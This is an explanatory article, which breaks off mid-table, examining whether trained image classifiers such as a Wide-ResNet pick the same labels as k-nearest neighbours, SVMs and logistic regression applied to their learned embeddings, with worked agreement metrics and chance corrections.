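# Whether deep networks classify like k-nearest neighbours in their learned embedding space

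## What is being compared when a network is called a nearest-neighbour classifier?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "frog". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are chains of layers that each turn one array of numbers into another. Training on labelled examples sets the network's parameters, the millions of adjustable numbers inside it. K-nearest neighbours (k-NN) is a much older method that needs hardly any training. It keeps every labelled example, finds the k examples most similar to a new picture, and gives the picture the most common label among them.

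Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) argued in *DNN or k-NN* that deep networks and k-NN are more alike than they seem. When k-NN compares images using the numbers a trained network computes just before its last step, rather than the raw pixels, it picks nearly the same labels as the network. The match was closest for the deepest network they tried.

### From image to class probabilities

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels amounts to 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The largest network in the 2018 study is a Wide-ResNet 28-10, a design from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016). The 28 is the number of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image and record the result at each position. One filter's results form a channel. The 10 is the widening factor, which means that most layers have ten times as many channels as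 in an earlier, thinner design.

The first layer turns the photograph into 16 channels, each still 32 by 32. Three groups of residual blocks follow (a residual block adds its result to its input). The first group produces 160 channels of 32 by 32, the second 320 channels of 16 by 16, and the third 640 channels of 8 by 8. Average pooling then replaces each 8 by 8 grid with its mean, leaving 640 numbers.

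Those 640 numbers are the image's embedding, the vector that a network computes for an input at its penultimate layer, just before the final linear layer. People who search for similar images often take their vectors from the same layer. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) explains that earlier hidden layers are very large, may capture meaning poorly, and can have features too entangled for distances to be very informative. Cohen and colleagues added a step to the standard design, dividing each embedding by its length so that all embeddings lie on a sphere of radius one and the distance between two of them depends only on the angle between them.

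The final linear layer multiplies the embedding z by a table of weights W and adds an offset for each class, s = Wz + b. The results are the logits, one score per class. Softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

*Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), works through a softmax example with three classes. Exponentiating the logits 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The final linear layer and the softmax together make up the softmax head.

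With ten classes, the softmax head has 6,410 of the network's 36.5 million parameters (640 weights and one offset per class). The rest compute the embedding. So the claim that a network classifies like k-NN concerns only the last step. The question is whether the softmax head and k-NN pick the same class when given the same embedding.

### Other classifiers on the same vectors

A researcher first trains the network in the usual way and then freezes its weights. The researcher passes each training image through the network again and stores its embedding with its label. A training set of 50,000 images becomes 50,000 labelled points in a 640-dimensional space. Any classical classifier can then learn from these points. The frozen network embeds each test image, and the classical classifier labels the embedding. Cohen and colleagues did this with k-NN and two linear methods.

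Fitting a k-NN classifier only means storing the training points. To classify a query, the classifier computes the distance from the query to every stored point and takes a vote among the k closest. The distance is usually Euclidean (L2, the straight-line distance) or L1 (the sum of the absolute differences along each coordinate). The study used k = 30. *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) traces the method to Fix and Hodges in 1951 and cites a guarantee by Cover and Hart that, under fairly general assumptions, the single nearest neighbour has at most twice the error rate of the best possible classifier given complete knowledge of the underlying statistics. This guarantee holds in the limit as the training set grows, and the error rate with a real training set can be much higher.

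A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training points. Where the classes overlap, it allows some points on the wrong side but penalises them. With more than two classes, a common approach is to fit one boundary per class, separating that class from the rest, and pick the class with the highest score.

Logistic regression also computes a linear score for each class, but passes the scores through a softmax and chooses the weights that make the training labels most probable. Li and colleagues note in their slides that "softmax classifier" and "multinomial logistic regression" are two names for the same model. Logistic regression on frozen embeddings therefore has the same form as the network's own softmax head, but the head learned its weights while the embeddings were still changing, whereas logistic regression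 is fitted after they are fixed. Close agreement between the two is to be expected. k-NN is the more interesting comparison because it has no weights and its boundary can bend around individual points.

An example in the plane shows how the rules can assign the same query to different classes. Class A has the points (0, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1). Class B has (4, 0), (4, 2) and (5, 1). The query is (3.2, 1).

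| Training point | Class | Distance from the query |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | A | 0.20 |
| (4, 0) | B | 1.28 |
| (4, 2) | B | 1.28 |
| (5, 1) | B | 1.80 |
| (0, 0) | A | 3.35 |
| (0, 2) | A | 3.35 |

With k = 1 the answer is A, because the closest point belongs to A, but with k = 3 two B points outvote it and the answer is B. The SVM's widest gap is between the rightmost A point and the two leftmost B points, so its boundary is the vertical line at 3.5. The query is left of that line, so the SVM's answer is A. Logistic regression also gives a vertical line, because the points are symmetric about the query's height, but the line's position depends on regularisation, here a penalty on large weights. The line is close to 3.5 when the penalty is very weak, but a very heavy penalty moves it to about 2.67, the average horizontal position of the six points, and the answer changes to B.

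The query was an awkward one by design. Move it to (0.5, 1) or (4.5, 1) and all these rules agree.

### The datasets and the networks

The study used three standard collections of small images. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes handwritten digits, centred and scaled to a common size. Different people wrote the training and test digits. The other two collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, come from a set of 80 million tiny photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten categories for the first, such as airplane, cat, frog and ship. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, spread over a hundred finer classes. Many of these are closely related, such as beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale, which all fall under "aquatic mammals".

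| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Training images | Test images | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 on average |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500 |

Cohen and colleagues also trained two networks much smaller than the Wide-ResNet. One is LeNet, a convolutional network from 1998 with a few layers. The other, which they call MLP-640, is a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. Its first layer of weights connects the pixels to 640 hidden units, which form the embedding, and its second connects those units to the classes.

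All three networks thus produce an embedding of 640 numbers, which is then divided by its length. Matching the number of dimensions is useful because k-NN accuracy depends heavily on it. *Continual Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2019) measured k-NN on MNIST in the internal space of a model with random, untrained weights. As that space gained dimensions, the error fell from about 59% to about 11%.

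The networks were trained conventionally, for 50,000 steps of 200 images each on the two CIFAR sets, or 200 passes through the data, and for 1,000 steps on MNIST, or a little over three passes. Random crops varied the training images, and mirror flips also varied the CIFAR images. The loss was cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the softmax head gives to the correct label. This loss has no term for neighbours or distances between examples, so any resemblance to k-NN has to come about indirectly.

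### Why the question arose

Memorisation means fitting the training labels exactly, including labels that follow no pattern. Generalisation means doing well on inputs outside the training set, and researchers often measure failure to generalise by the gap between test error and training error. Statistics textbooks describe the two as in conflict, because a model flexible enough to store noise should do badly on new data.

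Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, made that view hard to hold for deep networks. They took standard networks, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained as before without retuning anything. A small version of the Inception network, trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), gave these accuracies:

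| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Chance on ten classes is 10%. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. A network that can memorise a whole dataset of random labels still generalises when trained on the real ones. Its size is the same in both cases, so size cannot explain the difference.

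*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws only a narrow conclusion from the experiment, which is that deep networks can generalise, but guarantees based only on a network's architecture are usually too weak to explain why. It concludes that an explanation also has to account for something else, such as the geometry of the data or the bias of the training algorithm. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes it as a puzzle that fitting the training data perfectly does so little harm.

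k-NN offers a familiar case of the same behaviour. With k = 1 it gets every training example right whatever the labels are, because the closest stored point to a training example is the example itself. Give it random labels and it scores perfectly in training and at chance on new images, just as Zhang's networks did. Give it true labels and a sensible distance, and it generalises. Cohen and colleagues chose it for this reason, as the ideal model that "perfectly memorizes the data". Strictly, that description fits k = 1 better than the k = 30 of their experiments, where an example's own label is only one vote in thirty.

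k-NN needs a sensible distance between images, and distance on raw pixels works well for MNIST but badly for photographs. Sinha and Ram (2020), in *Neural Neighborhood Encoding for Classification*, tried values of k from 1 to 64 on raw pixels and reached an accuracy of 97.36% on MNIST, 31.65% on CIFAR-10 and 14.38% on CIFAR-100. The Wide-ResNet of Zagoruyko and Komodakis gets about 96% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on CIFAR-100. Linear rules also do poorly on pixels. *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* (2014) reports an error of 59.7% for a linear SVM on CIFAR-10. The slides by Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with pixel distance using a portrait and three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three copies are the same pixel distance from the original, though a viewer would hardly notice the shift. k-NN probably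 does better on MNIST because the digits are centred on a black background and vary little within a class.

k-NN can come much closer to a network's accuracy when it uses embeddings instead of pixels. In a table of results that *LapSum* (2025) partly reprints from earlier work, k-NN on CIFAR-10 goes from 35.4% on pixels to 91.1% on the features of a trained convolutional network, while a convolutional network trained with cross-entropy gets 91.3%. Much older results on MNIST hinted at this. The results page kept by LeCun and colleagues has a 1998 entry for LeNet-4, a relative of the LeNet above, with a test error of 1.1%. The next entry, for the same network with k-NN in place of the last layer, has the same error.

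Equal error rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes on different images. Both versions of LeNet-4 had an error of 1.1%, or 110 mistakes in 10,000 images, but the table doesn't show whether they got the same 110 wrong. They could have disagreed on as many as 220 images.

### Two conjectures

The second version of the 2018 paper proposes two distinct ideas. The first is that a network generalises by learning a new metric, a measure of distance between images, under which k-NN generalises. For example, two photographs of frogs may be far apart in pixel space but have nearby embeddings after training. The LeNet-4 entry and the CIFAR-10 figures above support this idea.

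The second conjecture is that the softmax head then predicts as k-NN would in that space. This is a stronger claim because it requires the same answer on each image, including the same mistakes, and not just the same overall score. Cohen and colleagues report that agreement approaches 100% for very deep networks at the end of training. In their account, a network behaves like k-NN on new data only when it has not overfitted.

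They also put the second conjecture more strongly, as a claim that the network's predictions are "based on a k-NN search". They propose that training writes information about neighbours into the network's weights, which become "an efficient nearest neighbor explorer for unseen data". The network cannot literally run a k-NN search, because on CIFAR-10 that would require 50,000 stored embeddings, some 32 million numbers, and the softmax head has only 6,410 parameters and no training images. If the weights do encode neighbours in this way, the network and k-NN should pick the same labels. But they could also agree for another reason, for instance because the classes lie so far apart in the embedding space that almost any reasonable rule would separate them.

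## How is agreement measured, and how much would arise by chance?

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can still disagree on many images, so agreement has to be measured image by image. Cohen and colleagues used three measures that compare the predicted classes and one that compares the class probabilities.

### Agreement rate, MC and ME

The agreement rate, P_SAME, is the share of inputs to which the network and a second classifier give the same class, right or wrong. Two further measures split this up according to whether the network was right. With k-NN as the second classifier, and a vertical bar for "given that", they are:

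MC (mutual correctness) = P(k-NN is right | the network is right)

ME (mutual erroneous) = P(k-NN gives the same wrong class | the network is wrong)

The three are linked. Let a be the network's accuracy. On the share a of inputs where the network is right, k-NN matches it exactly when k-NN is right too, which happens at rate MC. On the other 1 − a, k-NN matches it at rate ME. Adding the two groups gives

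P_SAME = MC × a + ME × (1 − a)

For the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.9522, MC was 0.999 and ME was 0.965. The formula gives 0.9512 + 0.0461, or about 0.997, and the reported agreement rate is 0.9971. In a test set of 10,000 images, k-NN disagrees with the network on about 10 of the 9,522 images the network gets right and about 17 of the 478 it gets wrong.

Those 17 images, which are the 1 − ME part, include both cases where k-NN made a different mistake and cases where k-NN was right and the network wrong. The accuracies give a rough idea of the split. With k = 30, k-NN scored 95.23% on average over ten runs, almost exactly the network's 95.22%. Since k-NN misclassified about 10 images that the network got right, it must have correctly classified about 10 that the network got wrong. So k-NN may have been right on more than half of the 17, although the rounding of MC means the number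 could be anywhere from about 6 to 15.

ME is calculated from few images when a network is accurate, and it is undefined when the network makes no mistakes, in which case Cohen and colleagues set it to 1. In one of their training runs, the network reached 99.972% accuracy on the CIFAR-100 training set, so ME depended on only 14 images and fluctuated from step to step.

### Comparing probabilities

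k-NN also produces probabilities of a kind. If 24 of 30 neighbours are frogs, its vote share for "frog" is 0.8. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the softmax probabilities q are from the vote shares p:

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Cohen and colleagues averaged this divergence over all inputs. It is zero when the two distributions are equal. A class with no votes adds nothing to the sum, but if p and q were swapped, it would make the divergence infinite, because the softmax gives every class some probability.

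The KL divergence can be large when the chosen classes match and tiny when they differ, as three two-class examples with k = 30 and natural logarithms show:

| k-NN votes | Softmax probabilities | Same class? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 0 | 0.99, 0.01 | Yes | 0.010 |
| 30 to 0 | 0.51, 0.49 | Yes | 0.673 |
| 16 to 14 | 0.49, 0.51 | No | 0.004 |

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use similar pairs of probabilities to argue that comparisons of language models should take confidence into account. But differences in confidence can be irrelevant to whether a network classifies like k-NN. Doubling every logit leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises its softmax probability, which changes the KL divergence. In the 2018 networks each embedding has length one, so the size of the logits depends on the size of the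 head's weights and offsets. A penalty on large weights can therefore raise the divergence from a unanimous vote without changing any prediction.

### Correcting for chance

Two accurate classifiers agree on most inputs whatever their methods, because both are usually right, so an agreement rate of 0.997 is less decisive than it sounds. If each has accuracy a, their mistakes together cover at most 2(1 − a) of the inputs, and they agree on the rest. They therefore agree on at least 2a − 1 of the inputs, which is 0.904 at the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

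A more useful baseline is the agreement between two classifiers whose mistakes are independent. They are both right on a² of the inputs and both wrong on (1 − a)². If their mistakes fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong classes, they pick the same wrong class once in K − 1 times, so

P_chance = a² + (1 − a)² / (K − 1)

Goel and colleagues build the same assumption into their measure for multiple-choice questions. The corrected score is then the share of the possible improvement over chance that the two classifiers achieve:

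score = (P_SAME − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance)

It is 0 at chance and 1 when the two always agree. For the Wide-ResNet and k-NN it works out as follows.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, a | 0.952 | 0.790 |
| Lowest possible agreement, 2a − 1 | 0.904 | 0.580 |
| Agreement by chance | 0.907 | 0.624 |
| Reported agreement | 0.9971 | 0.981 |
| Chance-corrected score | 0.97 | 0.95 |

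The network and k-NN disagree on 29 CIFAR-10 test images, where about 930 disagreements would be expected by chance, and on 190 CIFAR-100 images, where about 3,760 would be. CIFAR-100 has more than six times as many disagreements, but the two datasets are close after correcting for chance, with about 3% of the expected disagreements on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100.

Suppose one classifier repeats another's answer on some share of inputs and answers independently, with the same accuracy, on the rest. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that a score of this form then equals the share of repeated answers. On that reading, k-NN behaves on CIFAR-10 as if it repeated the network's answer on 97% of inputs and answered independently on the rest.

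Networks confuse cats with dogs far more often than with trucks, so the assumption that mistakes spread evenly is false, but this hardly affects the scores. Even if two independent classifiers always picked the same wrong class when both were wrong, chance agreement would rise only to 0.909 on CIFAR-10 and 0.668 on CIFAR-100, and the scores would be 0.97 and 0.94.

The choice of formula matters more. The best-known correction is Cohen's kappa (1960, by a different Cohen), which computes chance agreement from how often each classifier uses each label. With ten equally common classes, chance agreement is only 0.1, so kappa for CIFAR-10 is 0.997, almost the same as the raw agreement rate. Goel and colleagues list kappa on predicted labels among the measures that do not adjust for the classifiers' accuracy.

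Compared against the same baseline, ME is more informative than MC. If the two classifiers made independent mistakes on CIFAR-10, MC would equal the accuracy of k-NN, 0.952, which is not far below the observed 0.999. ME would be about 0.005, but the observed value is 0.965.

With 10,000 test images, sampling error is modest, at about ±0.01 for both corrected scores by a rough binomial calculation. The error is larger for smaller test sets. In simulations with a true score of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 images. They recommend bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test images many times with replacement and recomputing the score each time.

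### How often do two networks agree?

Classifiers can easily agree more often than they would if their mistakes were independent, because some photographs are blurred, oddly cropped or wrongly labelled, and almost any good classifier will get them wrong. A stricter test is to train a second network of the same design separately and measure how often it agrees with the first. If it agreed as often as k-NN does, the match with k-NN would be unremarkable.

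Separately trained networks share many of their mistakes. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet and recorded what share of the copies classified each image correctly. Most of these shares were near 0 or 1, meaning that nearly all copies got the image wrong or nearly all got it right. If the copies had made mistakes independently, most shares would have been close to the average accuracy.

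Hacohen and colleagues also scored each image by how early in training the networks learned it. The scores from two groups of 13 ResNet-50s had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another deep design, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and much less accurate network. These correlations describe the order of learning and cannot be converted into an agreement rate.

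Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers on separate halves of the data and found that the two agreed about as often as each was right. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, expected much more agreement between networks that shared all their training data and differed only in their random starting weights or the order of the examples, but found only slightly more. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, which is 1 − P_SAME for two networks. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same rate to compare CIFAR-10 networks after a tiny change to their weights.

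Jordan (2023) gives a short proof in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that disagreement between training runs should equal their error if the runs are calibrated as a group. Let q_c be the share of many training runs that assign an image to class c. Two random runs disagree on the image with probability Σ q_c(1 − q_c). If the runs are calibrated as a group, then among images that 30% of runs classify as cats, for example, 30% are cats. The correct class is therefore c with probability q_c, and a random run misses it with probability 1 − q_c, so the average error is also Σ q_c(1 − q_c). Jiang and colleagues proved the result first. They found that groups of networks come close to this calibration in practice, but they did not prove why.

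Jordan's experiments show how much individual predictions vary between runs. Across 60,000 runs of a small residual network on CIFAR-10, differing only in random seed, average accuracy was 94.42%. The network classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%.

The rule from Jiang and colleagues gives a rough baseline for the Wide-ResNet, though they derived it from other networks. The Wide-ResNet's error on CIFAR-10 is 4.8%, so a second Wide-ResNet should disagree with it on about 3.7% to 4.8% of images. On CIFAR-100, where the error is 21.0%, the range is about 16% to 21%.

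| Compared with the network | CIFAR-10 agreement | Corrected score | CIFAR-100 agreement | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent classifier | 0.907 | 0 | 0.624 | 0 |
| Second network (estimate) | 0.952–0.963 | 0.49–0.60 | 0.790–0.838 | 0.44–0.57 |
| k-NN on the network's embeddings | 0.9971 | 0.97 | 0.981 | 0.95 |

A second network disagrees with the first about half as often as expected by chance, while k-NN's disagreement with the first network is close to zero by the same measure. Images that are hard for every model cannot explain a gap that large, so k-NN must also reproduce the mistakes specific to one training run.

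But k-NN has an advantage over the second network because it uses the first network's embeddings. If k-NN agrees with the first network more often than the second network does, that shows that the embedding largely determines the first network's answer. Showing anything specific to nearest neighbours would require comparing k-NN with other classifiers on the same embeddings, such as an SVM.

Vision research uses a related measure, error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced in *Beyond accuracy*. It applies the kappa formula to whether each answer is right or wrong. For classifiers with accuracies a₁ and a₂, chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so it is a looser measure than P_SAME. Klein and colleagues point out that it is always 0 when exactly one classifier is perfect, and undefined when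 both are.

The highest value Geirhos and colleagues found between two networks was 0.793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on 160 line drawings made from photographs. The k-NN match on CIFAR-10 would score roughly 0.98 on the same scale, but the two figures come from very different images, and 160 is a small sample.

Geirhos and colleagues also explain why no score of this kind can establish how a classifier works. Two classifiers that share a strategy must make similar mistakes, but different strategies can also lead to similar mistakes, just as quicksort and mergesort use different procedures to sort a list and always return the same result. Even an agreement rate of 1 would not show that the network does anything like a neighbour search.

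### Choices that move the result

The agreement rate also depends on how the researcher sets up k-NN. Seven choices matter, some of them only in particular circumstances.

- **Layer.** Moving k-NN from the embedding to an earlier layer generally lowers agreement, because the later layers have not yet done their part in separating the classes.
- **Pooling.** Before average pooling, the Wide-ResNet's last maps hold 40,960 numbers, and distances between them depend on where in the picture an object lies. The softmax head receives only the averages. Skipping the pooling should therefore lower agreement.
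- **Length-normalising.** Doubling an embedding doubles Wz, so the largest logit usually stays the largest (the offsets can occasionally change this). Euclidean distances, however, do change. Dividing by length removes a difference that affects k-NN but barely affects the head's choice, and so should raise agreement. Cohen and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that it produces better clusters.
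- **Distance.** Between embeddings of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity therefore pick the same neighbours. L1 distance can pick others, with no fixed direction of effect, and made almost no difference to accuracy in the 2018 study.
- **The number of neighbours, k.** With k = 1, a single stray or mislabelled point can decide the answer, which tends to lower agreement where classes overlap. A larger k smooths this out, until k passes the number of training images per class. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, so with k = 1,000 at least half the votes come from other classes, and agreement should fall. Accuracy barely moved between k = 1 and k = 150.
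- **Ties.** With k = 30, two classes can get 15 votes each. Breaking ties at random should lower agreement slightly compared with favouring the class whose points are closer. An odd k rules out ties only when all the votes go to two classes. With k = 31, for example, the votes can still split 15, 15 and 1.
- **Self-neighbours.** This affects only agreement measured on the training set. If a training point may count as its own neighbour, k-NN with k = 1 agrees on every training image with any network that has fitted the training set perfectly, even one trained on random labels. Leaving the point out removes this artefact, which is much smaller at k = 30.

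Cohen and colleagues do not say how they break ties or whether an image can count as its own neighbour. The self-neighbour rule cannot affect the test-set figures of 0.9971 and 0.981, and the tie-breaking rule could affect them only through images with tied votes.

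## How closely do trained networks match k-NN, SVM and logistic regression?

Cohen and colleagues found the closest match on MNIST, the easiest of their three datasets. There, k-NN on the Wide-ResNet's embeddings (k = 30, L1 distance) had an agreement rate of 0.9998 with the network. The rate was 0.9971 on CIFAR-10 and 0.981 on CIFAR-100.

On MNIST, an agreement rate of 0.9998 means 2 disagreements in 10,000 test images. The network's test error was 0.6 points higher than its training error, so it misclassified at least about 60 test images. A classifier with the same accuracy but independent mistakes would disagree with it on about 120 images or more, which puts the chance-corrected score at about 0.98 or higher. This score is not clearly better than the 0.97 on CIFAR-10, because there could easily have been 0 or 4 disagreements instead of 2.

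The network learned by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of images. On the CIFAR datasets, the step size started at 0.1 and fell after 60, 120 and 160 passes through the data, by a factor of five each time. Zagoruyko and Komodakis used the same schedule.

### Changing k, the distance and the number of dimensions

Cohen and colleagues also checked whether k-NN's accuracy depends on how they set it up. They varied k from 1 to 1,000, tried both L1 and L2 distance, and repeated everything after principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. Keeping only the top 64 directions discards nine tenths of the 640 dimensions. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

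| k | Dimensions | CIFAR-10, L1 | CIFAR-10, L2 | CIFAR-100, L1 | CIFAR-100, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 95.24 | 95.23 | 78.91 | 78.91 |
| 1 | 64 | 95.25 | 95.24 | 78.87 | 78.85 |
| 5 | 640 | 95.26 | 95.25 | 79.00 | 78.99 |
| 5 | 64 | 95.23 | 95.24 | 78.96 | 78.97 |
| 30 | 640 | 95.25 | 95.23 | 78.97 | 78.98 |
| 30 | 64 | 95.20 | 95.22 | 78.97 | 78.95 |
| 150 | 640 | 95.25 | 95.21 | 78.97 | 78.98 |
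| 150 | 64 | 95.20 | 95.21 | 78.96 | 78.94 |
| 1,000 | 640 | 95.24 | 95.22 | 76.58 | 74.66 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 95.19 | 95.22 | 71.38 | 70.41 |
| Network | | 95.22 | 95.22 | 78.99 | 78.99 |

On CIFAR-10, all twenty k-NN scores lie within 0.04 points of the network's. On CIFAR-100, the scores are nearly as close up to k = 150, but at k = 1,000, twice the number of training images per class, accuracy falls to 76.58% with L1 and 74.66% with L2. PCA lowers accuracy by another four or five points at k = 1,000, though it made almost no difference at smaller k.

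The most surprising result is that k-NN does as well at k = 1 as with 150 neighbours, because a single neighbour is much less reliable than thirty where classes overlap. Most test images must therefore have neighbours that nearly all have the same label. The same seems to be true of the training images. On CIFAR-10, k-NN's test error was about 4.8%, which was 4.8 points above its training error, so it made almost no mistakes on the training set, even with thirty neighbours voting.

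These figures are accuracies, not agreement rates. If one classifier's accuracy is 3 points higher than another's, the two must disagree on at least 3% of images, and they may disagree on many more. On CIFAR-100 with k = 30, k-NN's accuracy is within 0.02 points of the network's, but the two disagree on 190 images.

### Agreement during training

On all three datasets, agreement rises during training and is highest at the end. Some of this rise would happen with any two improving classifiers. Two classifiers that make independent mistakes agree on about 28% of CIFAR-10 images when each is 50% accurate, and on about 90% when each is 95% accurate. ME is better evidence because chance hardly affects it. The Wide-ResNet's ME starts below the smaller LeNet's and ends above it.

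To test whether the randomness of SGD caused the match, Cohen and colleagues trained MLP-640 on MNIST with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every update from all 60,000 training images. They also left out data augmentation and weight decay. k-NN still matched the network closely, so they concluded that the match is inherent to the network rather than a result of the training strategy.

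The experiment shows only that random batches are unnecessary for the match in a two-layer network on an easy dataset. Both training methods minimised the same cross-entropy loss by following its gradient, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the loss. The experiment also did not include the Wide-ResNet, whose match with k-NN most needs explaining.

### SVM and logistic regression on the same embeddings

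A later version of the 2018 paper adds a comparison that shows whether the match is special to nearest neighbours. Cohen and colleagues fitted a linear SVM and logistic regression to the same embeddings, then compared k-NN and these two methods with the network throughout training. All three reached the network's test accuracy, and their predictions agreed with the network's on nearly every image, most closely in the deeper networks. The paper plots these rates but does not tabulate them, so it is hard to say which method is closest.

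Logistic regression was bound to do well, but the SVM and k-NN draw their boundaries in quite different ways. They still give nearly the same labels, most likely because the embedding separates the classes so clearly that the choice of method has little effect.

This weakens the stronger of the paper's two conjectures, that the network's predictions rest on a neighbour search. High agreement with k-NN would follow from that conjecture, but the same observation would also support the claim that the network "is" an SVM. In the later version, k-NN does differ from the two linear methods when a network overfits. But for a network that generalises well, agreement on test images gives no reason to prefer one description over another.

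The paper's second version puts a length-normalising layer before the softmax head, which may have made the match closer. Without this layer, a network can lower its loss on a correctly classified image by making the embedding longer, which enlarges the logits and pushes the probability towards 1. With the length fixed, it can lower the loss only by enlarging the head's weights or turning the embedding towards the right class. Training may then change the angles between embeddings more, and those angles determine which neighbours k-NN finds. Most image classifiers have no such layer, so k-NN may match them less closely.

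### An ordinary network on ImageNet

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) compared k-NN with the softmax head of a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Both classifiers used the same 2,048-number embedding. The k-NN classifier took a vote among the 20 nearest neighbours by cosine distance, and 20 was the best of the four values of k tested.

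They also tested both on altered or unusual images. ImageNet-R consists mostly of artworks, and ImageNet Sketch of black-and-white sketches. DAmageNet contains photographs with small changes designed to make classifiers mislabel them. In the Adversarial Patch set, each photograph has a printed patch intended to make ResNet-50 label the photograph "toaster".

| Test set | Softmax head (%) | k-NN (%) | k-NN minus head |
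|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.77 | −1.36 |
| ImageNet with corrected labels (ReaL) | 83.04 | 82.05 | −0.99 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.17 | 36.18 | +0.01 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 24.09 | 24.72 | +0.63 |
| DAmageNet | 5.93 | 7.59 | +1.66 |
| Adversarial Patch | 55.04 | 59.30 | +4.26 |

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, k-NN is 1.36 percentage points less accurate than the network, a small gap but far larger than any in the CIFAR-10 table. The two can therefore have an agreement rate of at most 0.986, which is lower than the CIFAR-10 rate of 0.9971 but could still equal the CIFAR-100 rate of 0.981.

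The split is clearer on the patched photographs, where the head and k-NN must disagree on at least 4.26% of the images even though they receive identical embeddings. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that comparing an image with training examples helps on unusual inputs. That may be so, but the patch targets ResNet-50's own output, so it attacks the head more directly than k-NN. On the sketches, which were not designed to fool a network, k-NN's advantage is only 0.63 points.

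k-NN also depends on whether the embedding suits the task. On CUB, a collection of 200 bird species, k-NN reached 85.46% using a network trained on photographs of wildlife, close to the 85.83% of a linear layer trained on the same embeddings. Using the embeddings of the ImageNet network instead, k-NN managed only 54.72%.

### Other architectures and training without labels

In *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested k-NN on ImageNet using embeddings from eleven networks, and for each network compared it with a linear classifier on the same kind of embedding. Some are vision transformers (ViT), which cut an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch, plus one for the whole image, called the class token. Swin is a related design.

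Four of the eleven networks were trained on labelled images (supervised training), and the other seven were trained without labels (self-supervised training). A common self-supervised method makes two altered copies of each photograph and trains the network to give them similar vectors. A self-supervised network has no softmax head for the classes, so researchers fit a linear probe, a linear classifier trained with labels while the network stays frozen.

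The table shows all four supervised networks and three of the self-supervised ones. For the last column, Jia and colleagues averaged the k-NN and linear classifier probabilities, using a tuned weight.

| Network | Training | k-NN (%) | Linear (%) | k-NN minus linear | Average of both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 72.65 | 76.01 | −3.36 | 76.39 |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 77.27 | 75.70 | +1.57 | 77.48 |
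| ViT-L/16 | Supervised | 80.25 | 79.20 | +1.05 | 80.41 |
| Swin-T | Supervised | 80.06 | 80.98 | −0.92 | 81.23 |
| ResNet-50 | Self-supervised (DINO) | 68.40 | 74.38 | −5.98 | 75.97 |
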